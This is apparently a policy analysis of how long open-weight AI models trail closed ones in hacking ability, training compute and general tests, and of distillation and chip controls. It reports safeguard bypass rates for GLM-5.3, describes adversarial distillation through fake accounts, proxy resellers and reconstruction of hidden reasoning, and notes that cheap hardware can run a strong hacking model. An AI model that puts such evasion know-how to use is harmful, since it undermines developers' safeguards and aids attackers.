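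Irregular also found a problem that affects most tests of finding flaws. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs it reviewed, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original code can more easily spot the changes. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so the problem doesn't clearly favour either side, but it makes every score on open-source software a less certain measure of skill.

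### Furniture and biology

A lag of six to seven months in hacking is not unusual for a single skill. It is about the same on Epoch's furniture-assembly test, although no developer has a safety reason to restrict that skill. This suggests that closed developers' filters and restrictions are not holding the followers back much in hacking, since the lag there would otherwise be longer than on a harmless test. The evidence is thin, because the furniture test is small and the two lags may have different causes. It still suggests that Epoch's general average of four months, calculated under its lenient rule, is low for a single skill.

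Biology and chemistry are the other fields in which developers most often cite danger as a reason for restrictions, but no one seems to have published a lag in months for either. AISI reported in December 2025 that frontier models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. It gave a lag of four to eight months for open-weight models in general capability, but none for these tasks.

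In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, which suggests a short lag in answering science questions. That is only a hint about the lag in helping someone through weeks of laboratory work, because in hacking the lagging models also looked closest on short questions and furthest behind on long tasks. Developers currently have to guess from other fields how long a biological capability will stay exclusive, and AISI warned against that inference.

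### Mythos Preview as a test of containment

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, because of its hacking ability, limited access to trusted organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the restriction. AISI evaluated the model that month, and this outside score can be used to measure how long others took to match it.

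Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the cyber range "The Last Ones", in three of ten attempts, and it solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level tasks (The Decoder, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*). The table compares it with other models on the same range. The average steps for the first two models come from Digital Today, the result for GPT-5.5 comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and the result for the newer version of Mythos Preview comes from Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The open-weight results come from AISI and from its joint study with CAISI.

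| Model | Access | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete attacks in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | closed, public | 16 | none |
| Mythos Preview (April) | restricted | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | closed, public | not given | 2 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | restricted | not given | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | open-weight | 11 | none reported |
| Kimi K3 (July) | open-weight | 17 | 1 |

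OpenAI, another closed developer, caught up sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement by releasing GPT-5.5. AISI measured it at 71.4 per cent on expert tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, which had scored 73 in an earlier evaluation. By July, UK AISI and CAISI had counted four publicly released closed models that had finished the range. Safeguards on the public versions kept most people from using the full capability, but Anthropic was no longer the only company that could offer it.

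Open-weight models took longer. Kimi K3, announced 100 days after Mythos Preview, completed on average one more step than Claude Opus 4.6 and five fewer than Mythos Preview. The difference in complete attacks is weaker evidence because there were only ten runs. A model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would succeed at most once in about 15 per cent of ten-run tests.

GLM-5.3 has a better claim to have matched Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in an Anthropic post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". Their claim rests on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 carried out complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The difference could easily be due to chance. Z.ai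 published the weights at the end of August, so on this test the containment window lasted a little under five months.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours restricting models like GLM-5.3, which gives it a reason to describe the model as dangerous. But it has no commercial reason to say that a free model equals its own restricted one, and CAISI's estimate of four months also puts GLM-5.3 at about the level of the April models. More importantly, ExploitBench covers only one stage of an attack on one piece of software. GLM-5.3 appears to have no published score on "The Last Ones", and its result of three scenarios out of 13 in Irregular's test suggests that it is much less reliable on long attacks than the latest closed models.

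By early December 2026, eight months after Mythos Preview's restricted release, an open-weight model had matched it at building working attacks, but no published result showed one matching it on the network range. A new model could change that quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, doesn't seem to have any range results yet.

Z.ai also held its model back, but only for two weeks, while selected security partners had access. It then released the weights under an MIT licence, which places almost no limits on use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so many more organisations can run it. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Epoch AI reported in October that the model had produced working attacks on six releases of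 the Firefox browser for roughly 1,000 dollars each. Defenders did benefit from the delay, since Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

### The cryptography announcements of December 2026

Several announcements in early December 2026 suggested that closed models had found a new threat to encryption. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that discoveries by leading AI companies threatened some of the cryptographic systems that protect sensitive information. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cloudflare and others then urged organisations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, according to The Times of Israel's *‘Do not underestimate’* (2026).

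The announcements don't measure the lag, because the NSA hasn't identified the discoveries and there is no score on which to compare an open-weight model. The public discoveries look less alarming. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, reports that a review group of cryptographers found no practical break of any standard in use, and that Anthropic's proposed attack would need more computation than attacks already known. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* quotes the American agencies as seeing no "immediate and widespread threat". The government hasn't said whether its warning concerns only Anthropic's papers, so it and the companies may be keeping more serious findings private.

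If so, they are withholding a piece of knowledge, which is harder to contain than a model. A rival could get it through a leak, a published paper or a human mathematician, without a model as good as the one that made the discovery. The lag between models is therefore at most an upper limit on how long the discovery stays secret.

Defenders may also need more time than a lag of several months gives them. *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) points out that better algorithms already exist and advises ordinary users to keep their software up to date. Cloudflare says that post-quantum encryption already protects 73 per cent of the human traffic reaching its network. But the NSA warns that some hardware can't be upgraded once it is in use, and that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. Upgrading afterwards won't protect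 the data they have already collected.

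## The lag in training compute

Test scores measure what a model can do, while training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, reflects part of what it cost to make. The best open-weight models trail the leading closed models by months on tests but by years on compute. Where estimates exist, the Chinese models that led the open-weight field in early 2026 used less training compute than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

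### How outsiders estimate training compute

Researchers count training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication) and write the totals with an exponent, so 5.8e24 means 58 followed by 23 zeros. For an open-weight model, the usual estimate needs two published numbers, the count of parameters and the count of tokens in the training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

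Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to calculate how to adjust the model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these three numbers gives 3.8e25 FLOP, which matches the figure in Meta's paper.

Many recent open models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the formula should include only the active parameters. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-Coder-V2 with 236 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active. For 10.2 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.3e24 FLOP. Using the full parameter count would give a figure 11 times too high.

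The other main method multiplies the hours the chips ran by their top speed and by the share of that speed they reached in practice. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, this gives 7.7e23, while the token formula gives 8.4e23. For Llama 3 70B, the two methods give 9.8e24 and 6.3e24 respectively, and Epoch AI used a value in between. So even a well-documented figure can be off by about a quarter.

Developers of closed models rarely publish these numbers. *Things that confuse me about the current AI market*, a 2024 forum discussion, repeats the rumour that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, using about 2e25 FLOP. At 300 trillion operations per second each, those chips would need a month at full speed, or three months at a third of that speed. Epoch AI gives a rough estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4, with a 90 per cent range from 8.2e24 to 4.4e25. It estimated the compute for the first Mistral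 Large from a press report that training had cost less than 20 million euros and a guess at the rental price of chips. For GLM-4, it combined a published token count with somebody else's speculation about the model's size.

Analysts sometimes infer a closed model's size from open models with similar scores, as Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* does in part. This is a reasonable way to estimate size, but it assumes that models with similar scores have similar sizes, so a compute estimate based on it couldn't show that closed models need more compute than open ones.

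Epoch labels its confidence in each model's entry as Confident, Likely, Speculative or Unknown. In one note, it explains that "Likely" means the true figure could be up to ten times higher or lower. Most of the open-weight estimates are Confident or Likely. Epoch gives no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3 Pro.

### Kimi K2.5, GPT-4 and Grok 4

The table uses Epoch AI's data to May 2026.

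| Model | Released | Access | Training compute (FLOP) | Label | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | closed | 2.1e25 | Likely | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | open-weight | 3.3e24 | Confident | 133.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | closed | 3.3e25 | Likely | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | May 2025 | open-weight | 4.0e24 | Confident | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | closed | 5.0e26 | **Speculative** | 147.4 |
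| Qwen3-235B (Thinking) | July 2025 | open-weight | 4.8e24 | Likely | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | open-weight | 4.9e24 | Confident | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | closed | 6.6e25 | **Speculative** | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | open-weight | 5.8e24 | Likely | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4, though Moonshot trained it with a little over a quarter of the compute. xAI's Grok 4 used about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scores slightly lower.

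The factor of 86 depends on a speculative estimate, and Grok 4 is unusual even among closed models. If the speculative compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are both right, xAI used more than seven times as much compute as OpenAI did for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. A more typical comparison is Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. These models came out three months apart and have nearly the same ECI, but Anthropic used about eight times as much compute as DeepSeek.

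The clearest case involves two open-weight models. Meta's published training compute for Llama 3.1 405B is six and a half times the estimate for Kimi K2.5, but Llama scores about 20 points lower. Within 18 months, open-weight developers had learned to train much more capable models with far less compute.

### Years behind in compute, months behind on tests

The compute lag is measured like the lag on tests, as the time since a closed developer first used as much training compute as a given open-weight model.

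In 2024, open-weight models lagged about as far behind in training compute as in capabilities. *Almost half of large-scale models have published, downloadable weights* (Cottier, You and Martemianova, 2024) counted 84 large downloadable models with known compute in June. Most had used between 1e23 and 1e24 FLOP, at least 20 times less than GPT-4, which was already more than a year old. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B came close to GPT-4's compute the same month, at 1.8e25 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-4's compute in July. That was 16 months after GPT-4's release, the same delay that TIME gives for matching GPT-4's capabilities.

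Since then the two lags have diverged. Each model below used less compute than GPT-4, so its compute lag is at least the time since GPT-4 came out. The test lags are the strict counts from Epoch's scores, except for DeepSeek V4 Pro's, which is CAISI's figure.

| Open-weight model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute lag at release | Lag on tests at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.3e24 | at least 1.8 years | 3.4 months |
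| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 4.8e24 | at least 2.4 years | 3.3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | 4.2e24 | at least 2.7 years | 7.5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8e24 | at least 2.9 years | 5.7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 9.7e24 | at least 3.1 years | about 8 months |

Errors in the estimates could change the last row. DeepSeek V4 Pro's figure is above the bottom of GPT-4's range, so it may have matched GPT-4's compute, three years later. The result also depends on using the best open-weight models rather than the largest. Llama 3.1 405B still has about four times the compute of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The first closed model to exceed Llama 3.1 405B's compute may have been Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023 and estimated at 1e26 in the forum discussion. If the largest open-weight model is used instead, the compute lag was about two years when Kimi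 K2.5 came out.

The lag is so long partly because compute per model has grown slowly at some closed developers. Epoch estimates that GPT-5, released 29 months after GPT-4, used only about three times as much compute. When the leaders' compute grows slowly, even a modest shortfall puts a follower years behind. Kimi K2.5 used about a quarter as much compute as GPT-4 and an eleventh as much as GPT-5, and those ratios are a better measure of its disadvantage than the three-year lag.

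These figures may already be out of date. Epoch AI has no compute figure for Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 or GLM-5.1, and nobody seems to have published one for Kimi K3 or any later open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, but the formula also requires its active parameters and token count. If it had the same share of active parameters as DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and the same token count as Llama 3.1 405B, its training compute would be about 2.3e25 FLOP, roughly GPT-4's level. Both assumptions come from older models, so this estimate shows only that the newest open-weight models could plausibly have passed GPT-4's training compute by now.

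### Why so much less compute costs only months

Interconnects, a newsletter whose author is a prominent advocate of open models, observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have far more resources for training and research, which would have led many people to expect their lead to grow. It estimates that the gap is holding steady at about six months.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 within two days of each other in August 2025. GPT-5 used about 13 times as much compute and scores 9.2 points higher, a lead of about eight months at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. Kimi K2.5 used an eleventh of GPT-5's compute and was six points behind the best closed model when it came out, which is in line with that. The OpenAI comparison has weaknesses, since the estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative and OpenAI may have kept its best methods out of gpt-oss-120b, which it was giving away.

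Better algorithms explain most of the contrast with GPT-4. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls, which imply that it halves every six to eight months. At that rate, it fell by a factor of 20 to 54 over the 34 months between GPT-4 and Kimi K2.5. Moonshot would therefore have needed about 5 to 15 times GPT-4's compute to reach Kimi K2.5's performance with the methods of 2023.

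The same trend explains much less of the gap between models released close together. It accounts for a factor of less than two in the 11-fold gap between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, and about 1.4 in the eightfold gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. That leaves a factor of about six unexplained in both cases. Some of it may be error, since a "Likely" estimate can be off by more than a factor of six.

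Developers with little compute may also use it better than average. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) calls efficiency their main way to compete, but also calls the shortage a huge handicap for running experiments, training bigger models and serving users. The table gives some evidence of this efficiency. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used almost the same compute and came out 11 days apart, and the Chinese model scores five points higher. OpenAI evidently either had no method for getting much more out of 5e24 FLOP or didn't use it for gpt-oss-120b.

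Copying could also account for some of the leftover factor, because a developer that trains on a stronger model's outputs benefits from the compute used to train that model. Epoch AI notes that the compute for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google distilled from Gemini 1.5 Pro, implicitly includes Pro's. By the same reasoning, if Moonshot trained a Kimi model on Claude's answers, the model's 5.8e24 figure leaves out some of the compute behind it.

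The figures can also miss reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. The published size of the training data doesn't include the tokens the model generates during this practice. A small amount of reinforcement learning can improve a model a lot. DeepSeek used it to build R1 on top of V3. Epoch's compute estimate for the May version of R1 is only a fifth higher than for V3, but R1's ECI is nine points higher, as large a gain as OpenAI got from 13 times the compute. For most closed models, outsiders don't know how much compute went into reinforcement learning.

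Training compute also leaves out running costs. As a commenter on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues, it used to be a good proxy for what a capability cost, but reasoning models have weakened the link because they spend much of their compute when people use them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) makes a similar point about benchmarks, where much of the recent progress has come from models that cost more to run. Low prices suggest that open-weight developers are not making up for small training runs by letting their models think for longer, though in principle they could. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid 45 times as much for Claude Opus 4.5 as for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Prices include profit margins, but these are probably not large enough to hide higher running costs for open-weight models.

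The last possibility is that large training runs produce abilities that the tests miss. In the 2026 forum study, open-weight models trailed about twice as far on private tests as on public ones. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) calls open models qualitatively less useful for general work in theoretical physics, and gives a common rule of thumb that they lag by six months to a year. So public tests probably understate how far open-weight models lag. But a year is still far less than the three-year lag in training compute, and no user or tester seems to have found an ability on which open-weight models are that far behind.

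Closed developers could settle part of this by publishing the training compute for each model, with reinforcement learning listed separately. If the leftover factor of six came from bad estimates, it would then disappear. Separating the effect of better algorithms from that of copying is harder. It would require training a model with about 5e24 FLOP on data known to contain no output from stronger models, then checking whether it scored near Kimi K2.5. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b can't serve as this test because OpenAI could have trained it on its own closed models' answers. Testers could check the running-cost explanation by giving each model the same budget per task. If extra compute gives models abilities that tests miss, open-weight models should fall further behind as tasks get longer and less familiar. AISI's simulated network attack and CAISI's program-rewriting test already provide some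 evidence of this, which makes this explanation harder to dismiss than the running-cost one.

### What it takes to run an open-weight model

Using a downloaded model takes far less compute than training one (*Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation*, 2024). The obstacle to running one is memory, because a computer has to hold all the weights in fast memory to reach a useful speed, even if it uses only a small share of them for each token.

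Nvidia's RTX 5090, the best gaming card in 2025, has 32 gigabytes of memory. Even after heavy compression, Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights would fill more than 40 of these cards, so in practice running it takes data-centre hardware. GLM-5.3, which matched Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, is much smaller. Epoch AI assumes that models take up 0.54 bytes per parameter after the usual compression to four bits. At that size, GLM-5.3's 320 billion parameters would fit on six RTX 5090s, which cost under 2,500 dollars each in August 2025. A small group could therefore use its own equipment to run the open-weight model whose hacking ability has worried people most.

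Even then, running a model locally takes expertise as well as hardware, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes. The paper adds that people without either can use open-weight models cheaply through hosting companies. These companies can log requests and ban customers, which restores some of the control that the developer lost by publishing the weights. An attacker who wants to avoid that has to rent or buy bare machines, which a government, a large company or a well-funded criminal group can do within days of a release. Universities can too, and the *Blueprint* recommends that physicists consider it, partly because their data would never reach an outside company.

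For an individual working alone, then, the lag ends later, when a model that is about as good fits on one ordinary graphics card.

### The lag on a single graphics card

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models small enough to run on the best consumer graphics card of the day lagged the frontier by six to 12 months. It fitted one straight line to those models' best scores over time and another to the frontier's, then measured the average distance between the two.

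| Measure | Average lag of models that fit on one card |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 7.4 months |
| Arena ratings | 12.4 months |

A direct count from Epoch's data gives similar results for two of the four. EXAONE 4.0 32B, released by South Korea's LG in July 2025, scored 74 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a level OpenAI's o1 had passed 222 days (a little over seven months) earlier. On the Intelligence Index, a small Qwen3 model from the same month was about six months behind. On Arena, the same Qwen3 model was under eight months behind, well below the 12.4-month average. This fits Epoch's finding that small models were gaining 125 rating points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models.

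Small models have improved this fast partly because developers train them on much more data. Epoch AI found that training data per active parameter in open-weight models had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022. Recent models had about 20 times what the best-known rule for efficient use of training compute recommends. Training a small model for longer adds a one-time cost, but the model is still cheaper to run than a larger one.

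Epoch's memory estimate can overstate how large a reasoning model fits on an RTX 5090. It assumes conversations of 8,000 tokens, which take up 6.6 gibibytes of the card's memory and leave room for a model of about 40 billion parameters. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would take 15 gibibytes and cut the maximum size to about 25 billion parameters. Epoch also warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag on real work may be somewhat longer than it estimated.

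Epoch had published no update by the end of October 2026. The only newer figure seems to be a forecast by Ahmad Osman in a talk published by AI Engineer (2026). He expects a model as good as GLM-5.2 to run on one RTX 5090 in late 2027, about 18 months after GLM-5.2's release. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so his date would put a single card about two years behind the closed frontier, twice the top of Epoch's range. But he calls his forecast conservative, and he was predicting when a small model would match a large one in general, which is harder than matching it on a few benchmarks. For anyone mainly concerned about individuals acting alone, a year or two is probably a better planning figure than the four to eight months that apply to organisations with their own servers.

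## What keeps the lag short and what could lengthen it

The top American labs have roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. That estimate, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), appears in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Given that gap, Chinese developers ought to be further behind than most tests show. They benefit because matching an existing capability gets cheaper every year. They have also trained on the answers of American models and rented American chips in other countries, and in the autumn of 2026 American companies and the US government began trying to stop both.

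### Matching an existing capability gets cheaper

Once a model has reached a given score, later models can reach it with less training compute. Researchers call the yearly drop in the compute needed "catch-up algorithmic progress." The best-known estimate of this drop, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is about threefold a year. It covers 2012 to 2023 and counts only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

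In December 2025 the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, argued for a much higher rate in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. For a given score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, the team listed the models that had reached it, kept only those that had used less compute than any earlier model to do so, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the compute was falling. Across a range of scores, the median fall was 16-fold a year. An average weighted by the author's own judgement was about 60-fold, which means the compute needed halves every two months. The author expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200.

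In the slower estimates that explained part of Kimi K2.5's efficiency, the compute needed for a given capability halves every six to eight months, a three- or fourfold drop each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that it falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

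Commenters on the MIRI team's post gave reasons to think the 60-fold estimate is too high. Benchmark tuning and leaked test questions may inflate the scores of later models more than those of earlier ones. Measuring from models that used unusually large amounts of compute, such as xAI's Grok, can also exaggerate the fall. But in score ranges without such models, the fall was still 16- to 26-fold, which one commenter found reasonable or slightly high. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, agreed that threefold is too low an estimate for catching up.

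A simple model connects these rates to a lag. Suppose a follower has 1/k of the leader's compute, the compute needed for a given score falls r-fold a year, and the follower's own compute grows g-fold a year. The follower reaches the leader's present level when r and g have together made up the factor of k:

lag in years = ln k / ln(r × g)

The table uses IFP's 16-fold gap and assumes, for illustration, that the follower's compute triples every year.

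| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Lag from compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 15 months |
| 16-fold | MIRI team, median | 8.6 months |
| 20-fold | MIRI team, expected for the next year | 8.1 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI team, weighted average | 6.4 months |

By the strict count on Epoch's index, the lag was about seven months in early 2026, so the fastest rate alone would explain all of it. However, that rate may include some gains from copying. The models that reach a score with the least compute probably include Chinese ones, and if their developers trained them on a stronger model's answers, the MIRI team's method counts the benefit as algorithmic progress.

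Catching up is cheaper than leading mainly because the leader has to find out what works. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review which found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. A follower that knows which method succeeded can skip many of the failed experiments. Followers can also pay less by waiting. ChinaTalk notes that leading labs pay a premium for the newest datasets and reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks that models practise on), and that sellers often offer them more widely and at far lower prices some months later.

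But followers still do a lot of research. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Even a developer that understood a new method the day it came out would need about three months to train a model with it. Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. It also suspects that better training data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress, and a stronger model's answers are a cheap source of good data.

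### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer chooses prompts that exercise the skill it wants its own model to learn. It sends them to a stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers and, if available, the reasoning behind them. It then discards the bad answers and trains its own model, the student, to produce the good ones.

Distillation is common and often legitimate. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its best image generator into smaller open-weight versions. The American companies object to what they call adversarial distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers in violation of its terms of use, often through fake accounts.

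The leading models' answers are valuable because their developers spent so much to make them possible. American developers now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A student model trained on those answers learns from the successful attempts without having to repeat the failures. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

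IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that a teacher's answers can interact unpredictably with the student's earlier training and don't always improve the student. Distillation also still requires chips. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists training compute and the number of answers collected among the factors that determine how good the student becomes.

### Allegations and answers

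In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, called Anthropic's report the most detailed of those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges and focused on agentic coding.

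Anthropic's second report, in September, described a much larger effort, in which five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts Alibaba's share at more than 151 million in three months. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for the February campaigns. At that length, 180 million exchanges would total 1.8 to 4.5 trillion tokens. That is 12 to 29 per cent of the amount of text on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, although each company would have had only part of it.

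OpenAI said it had disrupted an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that China's embassy called the accusations against the company entirely unfounded. Moonshot's explanation does not rule out distillation, because a model can benefit from a new architecture and from distillation at once. An anonymous person with knowledge of the company told Reuters that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters.

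Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts or how it traced the accounts to particular companies, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his staff in July that the company would not distil other developers' models. He reasoned that copying Claude would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but hardly ever overtake, according to the Chinese outlet LatePost, cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. Hindustan Times reports that few Chinese researchers think distillation is wrong, since American labs built their own models on freely obtained internet data.

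### How many months is distillation worth?

Nobody has directly measured how much copying shortens the lag. The most careful attempt to estimate it is IFP's, which ChinaTalk summarises. IFP estimated that a 16-fold advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. It used evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with distilling R1 to estimate that copying shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours likens that effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

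The split depends heavily on the first step. In the formula above, a 13-month lag means that r × g is about 13. If the follower's compute triples every year, the compute needed must be falling about fourfold a year, which is close to the slow estimates of algorithmic progress. With the MIRI team's median of 16-fold, compute alone would put China 8.6 months behind, and distillation would explain only about two months. Two is probably too low, because the MIRI team's rate may include distillation. On this evidence, distillation could explain anything from a couple of months to about half a year.

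Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a regular cycle of copying explains the steady lag since early 2025 better than independent innovation does. But a steady lag is weak evidence of copying, because the formula also gives a constant lag without copying if the compute gap and the two rates don't change.

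*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that Chinese progress would not stop or slow substantially without American models. It accepts that a frontier model's answers are an efficient way to get a new model's reasoning started, but argues that they are not the main driver of Chinese progress.

ByteDance may be the best real-world test of how much distillation matters, since it stopped while rivals such as Alibaba and Moonshot, by Anthropic's account, continued. Zhang acknowledged that the company was falling behind as a result. That supports the view that distillation helps, but he didn't say how many months behind it was, and ByteDance's models could slip for other reasons.

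### The defences of October 2026

In October Anthropic described how it had strengthened its defences against distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI both now hide their models' full reasoning, use classifiers to flag attempts to extract it and check any reasoning that customers send back through the interface. Anthropic also charges for requests that its model recognises as distillation and refuses. It says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90 to 99 per cent less data. OpenAI says its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost Anthropic 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, which suggests that the company takes the problem seriously.

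Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Even if their rate fell 90 per cent from September's, they would still collect about 3.6 million messages a month, enough to reach February's 16 million in about four and a half months. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of resellers who give Chinese customers access to Claude through overseas proxies, and some of them sell the customers' prompts and answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on the reconstructions improved greatly.

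Defences against distillation are weakest in agentic coding. When Claude edits files or runs tests, it usually does so on the customer's own machine, so the customer sees every action even if the reasoning stays hidden. A distiller can run the code to check whether it works. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers have copied most in coding.

### Chips at home and abroad

The US and Dutch governments have blocked sales of the most advanced chip-making machines to China since 2019, and American companies have needed a licence to ship Nvidia's H100 chips there since 2022. Since December 2024, American rules have also banned sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. Figures for the resulting gap vary widely because they compare different things.

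| What is compared | American advantage | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's output and Huawei's, 2026 | 25-fold (Huawei at 4%) | Anthropic |
| Nvidia's output and Huawei's, 2027 | 50-fold (Huawei at 2%) | Anthropic |
| AI computing power made by each country | about 50-fold | 80,000 Hours |
| Compute available to the top labs, with rented chips | about 16-fold | IFP |

The Huawei figures come from Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026), which cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product roadmaps. Huawei's share halves in 2027 because Nvidia's output is due to grow much faster. The comparison leaves out Google's and Amazon's own chips, which would widen the gap, and other Chinese chipmakers, which would narrow it. Anthropic also argues for tighter controls on chips and distillation, and says they could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would gain commercially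 from such a lead, and its forecast assumes that the policies work.

The gap between the labs is much smaller than the gap in chip production because Chinese companies use far more computing power than China makes. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Some of these chips are bought legally, including more than a million gaming and design cards that fall just under the export limits, and others are smuggled.

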